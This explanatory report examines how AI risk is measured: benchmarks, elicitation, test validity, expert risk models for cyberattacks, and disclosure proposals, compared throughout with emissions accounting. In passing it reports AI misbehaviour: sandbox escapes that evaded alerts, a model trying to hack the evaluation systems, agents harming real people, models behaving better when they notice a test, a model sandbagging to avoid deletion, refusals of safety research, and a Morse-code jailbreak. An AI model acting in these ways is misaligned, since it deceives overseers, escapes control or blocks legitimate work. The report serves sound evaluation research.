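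The rise from 8.4 to 15 days suggests that the newer model is considerably more useful, but both figures rely on estimates of what people could have done without a model, which nobody observed. A plan can take three weeks to reproduce and still be bad, as the feasibility scores suggest. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for helping experts develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have changed the company's conclusion.

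In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model or defeat its safeguards, then judge what they find. They may notice problems that no benchmark covers. But two teams can judge the same model differently, and a team that finds nothing may have tried the wrong methods. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release.

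Developers also give a model opportunities to misbehave and measure how often it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes such a test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. AISI confirmed no sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to engage with safety research.

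If testers see no sabotage in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A model with that rate would sabotage about 1,000 of every 100,000 similar tasks.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about cyberattacks

Developers' results are probably most comparable for cyberattacks. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, benchmarks that measure how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI used both for GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability (OpenAI, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Gemini 4 Argon against Google's own "critical capability levels". Anthropic and OpenAI have since released updated models.

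| Developer and model | Tests | Compared with | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and others | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 | Scores, and whether the model beats earlier Claude models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench, ExploitGym and others | GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's thresholds | Scores, and a risk level |
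| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Google's own cybersecurity assessment | Google's critical capability levels | Whether the model has reached a level |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. An ExploitGym score from Anthropic would be comparable with the 42.4% if both companies had used the same version of the test, with the same tools, time limit and number of attempts, but the percentages alone don't show whether they did. Because GPT-6 Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, that benchmark can't show whether OpenAI's next model is any better.

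Anthropic and OpenAI mostly compare each model with their own earlier ones. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Such comparisons are useful for tracking one company's models over time, as long as the tests and setup stay the same, but they don't show which company's model is more dangerous.

The thresholds differ too. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI treats a model as Critical if, roughly, it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a broad goal. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 puts cyber tests in a separate chapter from the evaluations required by its safety framework. Two models with the same hacking ability could therefore get very different labels.

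The labels for biology can be just as misleading. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed GPT-5.6 as "High" in biological and chemical risk, while Anthropic concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its CB-2 threshold. These results don't show that OpenAI's model is more dangerous, because the two thresholds cover different capabilities. High is about helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to do that, under a lower threshold called CB-1. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and much rarer expertise.

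OpenAI's 2025 definition of High also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High even if it added little to what people can get from other models today. A developer that used current tools as its baseline would report less uplift from the same model.

Thresholds and tests also change over time. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its framework, so the company's verdicts before and after the change may not be comparable. OpenAI handled a similar problem better when it changed some of its alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra. It added the model's results on the new versions to the system card, the equivalent of recalculating a base year.

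Developers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Testing Fable shows what the public could get from the model, while testing the model without safeguards shows what a thief could get. Comparing one developer's model without safeguards to another's finished product would be as misleading as comparing the emissions of two companies that draw their organisational boundaries differently.

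### How far the setup can move a score

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out its full ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the 100% run.

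ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but the gap between the OpenAI model's scores shows how much a setup can matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's model is 21 points ahead of Claude or almost 9 points behind, depending on which of its scores one uses. The standard scores give the fairer comparison, because Claude wasn't tested with a setup adapted to it.

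Hacking tests can be just as sensitive. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level, using fairly simple prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Newer models explain part of the improvement, but anyone who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what AI could soon do on this test.

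The number of attempts matters because a small chance of success adds up. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that has a 10% chance of completing each task on any given attempt would score 10% if testers allowed one attempt per task and about 65% if they allowed ten. The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A criminal looking for a flaw in a program can often try thousands of times and check immediately whether each attempt worked, while someone attempting difficult laboratory work may be able to fail only a few times.

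Testers also have to decide how to count refusals. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, but AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run would lower the success rate to about 16%. The 45% figure is closer to a measure of what the model can do, because the 16% figure also reflects how often it refused.

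To assess safety, testers usually want the strongest elicitation they can manage, because criminals may find a better setup after a model's release. To compare models, they need to use the same setup for every model, even if it suits some badly. A similar conflict arose over electricity in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which required companies to report two figures. AI developers could likewise publish one score from a standard setup, for comparing models, and another from their best attempt at elicitation, which would be a better guide to what a model can do.

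### Whether a test measures what it should

Song and colleagues find that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They also find that benchmarks and audits often have weak validity, meaning they don't measure what testers want to know. They divide the problem into internal, external and construct validity.

A test has internal validity if its scores reflect real ability rather than a quirk of the test. Cheating can undermine this. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A faked pass would have been evidence of hacking skill, but not of the skill the test was supposed to measure.

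External validity is the extent to which test results carry over to the real world. A model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a company whose security staff are watching, or it may do better than it did in the test because a real attacker can give it more time and advice.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the abstract concept it is meant to measure, such as deception. If a model gives its user a false answer in a staged conversation, testers have to work out whether it was deceiving the user or was just wrong. Song and colleagues note that tests of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experimental design.

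A repeatable test gives similar results when rerun under the same conditions, but testers sometimes have good reasons to change those conditions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents took action against real people during an evaluation. It had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. By October it had tightened that access and added real-time monitoring, and it resumed most of its testing. A model tested in October may therefore have had fewer tools than one tested in the spring, so a lower score wouldn't necessarily mean it was less capable.

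### Models that recognise tests

Measuring an emissions source, such as a boiler, doesn't normally change how much it emits. The best-known exception is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and cut their nitrogen oxide emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but AI models can come to recognise tests without their developers intending it.

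AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the test results are wrong. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary conversations, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from ordinary conversations. The most important question is whether the model behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it.

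Anthropic has measured something closer to this. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model then scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

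*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments suggesting that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness from a model, and decreased when they added it. If this holds for newer models, tests of how models behave will tend to underestimate bad behaviour in real use.

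A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, so a low capability score is reassuring only if the model was trying. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid being deleted. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

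Test awareness has no agreed measure either. IAPS cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 can't be compared with the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 to show a rise in test awareness, because the first counts correct identifications and the second counts runs in which the model considered that it might be being tested.

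After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began requiring new car models to pass emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. AI developers can also observe their models outside staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and deployment, as well as simulating deployment. Such evidence should be harder for a model to distort, but outsiders have more trouble checking it because they usually can't see how people use the model.

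### Attempts at common practice

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, sets out how developers should report chemical and biological evaluations, but does not standardise the evaluations themselves. Developers should explain, among other things, how the test relates to a real threat, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how well people did on the same tasks. They should also say what results would have overturned their conclusion, which is what Mowshowitz wanted to know about Anthropic's biology trial.

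Two developers could follow STREAM fully and still publish results that nobody can compare. But readers could see why the results differ, and other testers would have a better chance of repeating the work. The Protocol's transparency principle has a similar purpose, though it applies to inventories that are already calculated with a shared formula.

The US government's guidance gives more detail on how to run a test. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The guide could remove some of the differences in setup that make scores hard to compare, but it is voluntary, doesn't prescribe particular benchmarks or pass marks, and doesn't cover uplift trials or red-teaming.

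An international network of government AI institutes has tried to standardise the test itself in joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Exercises in 2025 covered performance in different languages and the safety of AI agents, including tests of fraud and cybersecurity. Developers don't have to use the network's tests in their own model reports.

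Agreements between some governments have so far standardised neither tests nor reporting. In May 2026, for example, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to collaborate on best practices in evaluation. AISI's open-source software may do more in the short term. Its Inspect toolkit gives testers a common way to run evaluations, and in June AISI began releasing more of the software behind its own tests. Two teams that use the same software, tasks and settings can rule out some accidental differences, but they still have to agree on how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and whether to count refusals.

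## From test results to an estimate of harm

An emission factor for AI risk would convert a test result into expected harm, just as a factor of 2.7 kilograms per litre converts the amount of diesel burned into the amount of carbon dioxide emitted. Researchers have tried to build such a conversion, mostly for cyberattacks. So far it depends heavily on expert judgement, and experts who looked at the same test results have given very different estimates.

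No single number is ever likely to convert test results into an estimate of harm, because the harm from an AI model depends on who can use it, what they want to do and how well their targets defend themselves. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected harm and notes that it can change with the conditions of deployment even if the model stays the same. The nearest thing to an emission factor is therefore a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI model's capability to a harm, with a probability and a severity at each step.

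### The form of a risk model

For harm that people cause deliberately, the basic formula is:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success**

An analyst does the calculation twice, once for a world without the AI system and once for a world with it. The difference is the harm the system adds.

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to extort money from large companies, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $50 million to the expected damage, for a total of $150 million a year.

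A test usually covers only one part of an attack. In this example, the criminals might have to get into the company's network (40% manage it), run their software there (50% of those), spread to other machines (25%) and make the company pay (40%). Multiplying the four probabilities gives the overall 2%. A model that writes convincing phishing emails might raise the first probability to 60% and the overall rate to 3%. Even if it got the criminals in every time, the overall rate would only reach 5% unless it also helped with the later steps. The same phishing score could therefore mean a lot of added harm or very little.

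Criminals can complete some steps of an attack in more than one way. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 15% of the time, and the two are independent, criminals who try both get in about 40% of the time. An analyst who modelled only phishing would underestimate the danger.

AI can also change the other parts of the formula. If the model in the example made attacks cheaper and criminals tried 120 times instead of 100, the expected damage would be $180 million, $80 million of it due to the model.

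The result is very sensitive to the success rate, which is hard to estimate. With 100 attempts and $50 million per success, plausible-looking guesses give these results:

| Success rate with the model | Expected damage per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $110 million | $10 million |
| 3% | $150 million | $50 million |
| 6% | $300 million | $200 million |

The highest and lowest success rates are less than four percentage points apart, but the added harm differs by a factor of 20. By comparison, emission factors for common fuels are usually accurate to within a few per cent.

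### A pilot study of one step

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tested whether experts could turn benchmark results into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which cybersecurity experts considered a criminal group attacking an S&P 500 company. They estimated the group's chance of completing only one step of the attack, creating and deploying working malware. Forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

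The researchers showed the experts five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. They then discussed and revised their answers.

On average, the experts thought the models of early 2025 would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%. They put the chance at 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

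The experts worked in two groups, and the averages hide a disagreement between them. For the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while the two remaining in the other both chose 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought puzzles are too neat to be strong evidence about real malware, which has to work in a messy environment. If the rest of the attack stayed the same, an estimate of 33% would add $32 million to a baseline of $100 million, and 60% would add $140 million.

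Both groups had the same information about the hypothetical model, so more puzzles of the same kind probably wouldn't have settled the argument. Murray and colleagues suggest human uplift trials instead.

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, but that doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. The final answer might have been different if that expert had been in another group.

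The mapping also went out of date quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Cybench was about 93% by July 2026, which leaves little room for higher scores to reflect how much more dangerous newer models are.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI then modelled whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes:

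**expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

For each scenario, the researchers first used crime statistics, threat reports and case studies to estimate the damage without AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

This takes a lot of expert time. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, with ranges and reasons. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and they covered just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

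In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. It seemed to lower the expected damage in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which lowered the averages, so the drop may be partly an artefact of the method.

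The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If one expert's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, the resulting total is one-eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

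The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Such risk models are therefore least certain about the most capable AI, which regulators most want to know about. Some of the spread did not reflect considered disagreement. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

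Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around all of a model's safeguards, and they leave out new defences. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue for publishing the numbers anyway because experts can see exactly where they disagree, while words like "significant uplift" tend to hide those disagreements. The pilot supports this argument, because its most useful result was probably the explanation for the split between the two groups.

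Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend it to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the job market, which have no single chain of events to model.

### A worldwide estimate

Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate how much damage the public release of one advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, would add worldwide. This Anthropic model from April 2026 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

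The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In the central case, public access to the model adds $67.9 billion a year. All the results scale with the starting figure, so the uncertainty in that figure alone gives a range of roughly $14 billion to $136 billion.

About 73% of the added damage comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The calculation assumes defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI helped them prevent three quarters of the added damage from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The researchers assumed most of the other inputs themselves and present the total as an illustration.

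They are more confident that public access would add over $1 billion a year in harm, a threshold taken from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Even the low end of their range is nearly 14 times that amount. A rough risk model can show whether harm exceeds a threshold when the estimate is far from it, much as a rough Scope 3 inventory can identify a company's largest sources of emissions. But the risk model couldn't show which of two similar AI models is more dangerous.

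For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence was too limited to support any figure. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge, while some of the main obstacles are physical or depend on practical skill. If one such step almost always fails and AI doesn't help with it, the overall chance of success stays low even if the model does well on those tests.

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but specialists haven't agreed on what counts as state of the art. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two leading approaches. One is SaferAI's. The other, which some of the same researchers proposed, uses a network of linked probabilities to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. If one developer reported $50 million of expected damage and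 another reported a 4% chance of crossing a limit, readers couldn't compare the two figures, even if both came from good models.

### What 272 experts expect

Researchers can also skip the chain of steps and ask experts directly about the outcome. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This survey is the source of the figures in their study of company disclosures.

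The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 types of AI risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

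The finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 was for a scenario in which organisations and governments carry on as usual. A second scenario assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With practical efforts |
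|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

These percentages are averages of opinions. If half of a panel said 0% and the other half 20%, the average would be 10%, a figure nobody on the panel believed. The confidence intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed or how likely they are to be right.

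The $100 billion threshold for financial losses also makes a "catastrophe" more likely than the word suggests, because smaller losses can add up to it. At the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated, losses from AI-assisted cybercrime would pass the threshold in under two years, mostly through ordinary fraud. An expert could therefore expect a "catastrophe" by 2030 without expecting any single disaster.

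The chances for different risks can't be combined either, because the categories in the study overlap. For example, a race between developers could lead one of them to release an unsafe model, which criminals then use in a cyberattack. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but if all 18 described the same event, it would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it.

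The experts' figures may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Those forecasters may know less about the technology, though. Events by 2030 won't provide much of a check, because a 10% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not.

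The study is still reasonable evidence about which broad areas deserve attention, and repeating it would show whether expert opinion is changing. It isn't precise enough to rank the leading risks, whose average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. It also can't help an investor judge whether one company's model is riskier than another's, because the questions were about AI in the world as a whole.

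### Whether deaths and dollars can be added

SaferAI's cyber models measure harm in dollars, but a developer's full account would also have to include deaths and possibly loss of control. Methane can be converted to CO2e because methane and CO2 both trap heat, though the choice of time horizon changes the result about threefold. Deaths and financial losses share no such physical effect, so any exchange rate between them is a judgement about values.

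Existing thresholds imply very different exchange rates between deaths and dollars. California's SB 53 treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to more than $1 billion in property damage, or $20 million per person. The Delphi study's scale puts a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Nobody intended either threshold as an exchange rate, but an analyst who used them that way would value a death 200 times more highly under SB 53 than under the Delphi scale.

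Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of each level might not be equivalent. They wonder, for instance, whether permanent authoritarian rule belongs closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Governments put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide whether a road safety measure is worth its cost. An AI standard could adopt one of these official values so that every developer converts deaths to dollars in the same way. This would work fairly well for accidents that kill a few people, but it is much less convincing for a disaster that kills a large share of the population, because such a disaster would also destroy the economy that gives dollars their value.

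Loss of control would cause a further problem because its severity could be almost unlimited. Suppose one expert puts a model's chance of killing all eight billion people at 1 in 100,000 per year, and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. The first estimate adds 80,000 expected deaths a year to the account, and the second adds 800. Either figure could exceed all the other entries combined, so the total would mostly reflect the entry with the least evidence behind it.

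Most researchers avoid combining different kinds of harm into a single total. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, measures each kind in its own unit, such as currency, hours of outage or people affected, and does not claim that non-monetary harms have a price. Anterola and colleagues count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, to avoid relying on a contestable conversion between the two.

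Reporting harms in separate units is more honest, but it limits comparisons. If one model adds $50 million in damage and two deaths a year, and another adds $80 million and one death, readers can't say which is worse without choosing their own exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Without that rate, they can rank two models only if one is at least as bad as the other on every measure.

Even within one unit, an average doesn't show how likely extreme losses are. A model that causes one extra $50 million attack every year adds the same expected damage as a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $50 billion disaster. Most governments would want to treat these two models differently. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount, and that their method probably doesn't capture extreme outcomes well.

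### Who counts harm that happens downstream

Most harm from a general-purpose model happens after the developer has handed it over, so most of a developer's account would correspond to Scope 3. The size and kind of harm depend on the customer. In an example from Saeri and colleagues' company study, a hospital and a retailer use the same vision model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and patients with darker skin suffer if it is less accurate for them. The retailer uses it to process returned goods and loses money if fraudsters learn to fool it.

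The developer can best improve the model's accuracy, while the hospital decides which patients to use it for and whether a doctor checks the result. So it makes sense for both to count the missed cancers, in separate categories, just as a steel mill and a car maker both count the same tonne of emissions.

The double counting would matter if somebody used the figures to charge developers for risk, divide liability or calculate a national total, because they would need a rule for splitting each harm. The Delphi study doesn't provide one. Its experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose developers at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all risks, and gave governments and other governing bodies similar scores. These scores reflect who the experts think should act, but they don't measure each party's share of the harm from a missed diagnosis.

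AI risk accounts could also miss harm completely, because a developer can argue that its model made no difference. Suppose two developers release equally capable models. Access to either one raises the criminals' success rate from 2% to 3%, and access to both raises it no further. Together, the models add $50 million a year in harm, but the amount each developer reports depends on the comparison it makes.

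| Compared with | First developer reports | Second developer reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without either model | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| A world with only the other model | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second comparison has some merit, because withdrawing only one of the models would achieve nothing. But if every developer used this comparison, nobody would report any of the harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's framework takes other developers' behaviour into account through the idea of "marginal risk". A common baseline without AI would be better for estimating how much harm AI causes, even though it leads to double counting.

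### Models that leave the developer's sight

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see how people use it, refuse some requests and close accounts. If the model is open-weight, anybody can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer can then no longer do these things, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

Anterola and colleagues represent the difference with a multiplier. Ordinary public access to a model on the developer's servers counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less, and open weights can count as more. In the worked case, an invented multiplier of 0.1 for vetted access would reduce the added harm from $50 million to $5 million, and an invented multiplier of 2 for open weights would raise it to $100 million.

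If a model runs on the developer's servers, an auditor could check part of the multiplier, for example by testing how often people with false identities pass the vetting or how often users get around the safeguards. Nobody has published enough of this data, and the researchers' own multipliers are assumptions. Most of these checks don't apply to an open-weight model.

An oil company doesn't see where motorists burn its petrol, but it can estimate the emissions from the litres it sold, because each litre has a known emission factor. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see how people use it either. The developer may know how many people downloaded the model, but that isn't enough to estimate harm, because one download could lead to no harm or to thousands of copies in criminal use. If the standard assigned the harm only to whoever deployed the model, it would probably leave out most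 deliberate misuse, because criminals won't file risk reports.

### What incident records contain

Records of past incidents could supply some of the missing numbers. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect news reports of harm involving AI, group them by incident, and name the alleged developer, deployer and victims. AI developers also publish reports of misuse they have detected. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

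Both kinds of record help researchers build realistic scenarios, but they are poor sources for estimating rates. If a developer closes 200 accounts for attempted hacking one year and 400 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have got better at detecting it. Researchers also can't tell from the number of closed accounts how many attackers went unnoticed, or how many of those caught would have succeeded without AI.

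Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised similar concerns, including that developers might highlight their successes and not their failures. Incident records often omit which AI tools the attackers used, and the main public lists of software flaws typically don't show whether anyone used AI to find or exploit them. Estimates of the damage also vary a lot between sources, which makes it hard to check a risk model against past incidents.

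Official figures can be far too low. Anterola and colleagues cite the FBI's internet crime centre, which received 859,532 complaints in 2024 with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That is about a thirtieth of the $500 billion global estimate. The two figures cover different places and kinds of loss, and the researchers treat the reported losses only as a lower bound.

Even with perfect records, confirming a risk model for rare attacks would take many years. In the worked case, the criminals succeed twice a year on average without the AI model and three times with it. But even without it, they would succeed three or more times in about a third of years by chance. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 15 years of complete records, and by then criminals would be using very different AI models.

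Predictions about common crimes are easier to check. If a risk model predicted that AI would increase successful phishing attacks by half, and complete records normally showed thousands a year, the increase would be visible within months. Investigators would still have to work out whether AI had caused it. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get harder as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, because fewer attacks without AI will be left for comparison.

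## Proposals for a shared AI risk measure and the objections to them

Proposals for a shared measure of AI risk differ mainly in what they would standardize: a few metrics shown on a label, the list of risks, the format of test results, or a single estimate of expected harm. None is ready to be used in a disclosure rule, but the common format for test results needs the least further work.

### A label with a few common metrics

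*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI system carry a "nutrition label" that software can read. The label would have to cover bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, with further fields for the system's purpose, its known limits and its legal category in each jurisdiction. A company that sells the same system in Europe, the United States and China now has to document it separately for each. A single label could serve all three, which would help small companies most because they can least afford the duplication.

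Their precedents come from data protection and software security. Companies put the EU's data protection law into practice partly through ISO 27001, an existing standard for information security. Software bills of materials, which list the components in a program, spread in the United States because the government began requiring them from its suppliers.

The sample label describes an invented system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. One entry is a disparate impact ratio of 0.87, which usually means that one group gets a certain result 87% as often as another. For example, the system might mark 100 of every 1,000 men as urgent but only 87 of every 1,000 women. The label also lists 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from training and includes a warning that nobody has validated the system for children.

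The ratio alone doesn't show that the system is unfair, because the men may have been sicker. It is also hard to compare with the figures on other labels. Because countries define fairness differently, Wasi and colleagues let developers choose their fairness metrics as long as they explain the choice. One developer could report how often each group gets a given result, and another could report how often the system makes mistakes about each group.

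A more serious limitation is that none of the required metrics covers cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, so a model that was very useful to criminals could have an excellent label. The label does have a security field, but developers would fill it with descriptions of known weaknesses and threats.

### A list of risks for each sector and role

Saeri and colleagues would standardise which risks companies have to address. They argue that companies left to choose will report the risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public. Their scheme has three tiers:

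- **Common core:** all large companies report on a few risks that affect nearly everyone, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.
- **Sector:** companies also report on risks to which their industry is especially vulnerable, such as fraud in finance.
- **Role:** companies also report on risks they are responsible for because of what they do with AI. For example, those that deploy AI would cover harm from several AI systems interacting.

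Saeri and colleagues compare their own scheme with emissions accounting. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol separates a company's own emissions from its value chain's, and IFRS S2 refers companies to guidance for their industry. Saeri and colleagues similarly ask different things of a bank and a model developer.

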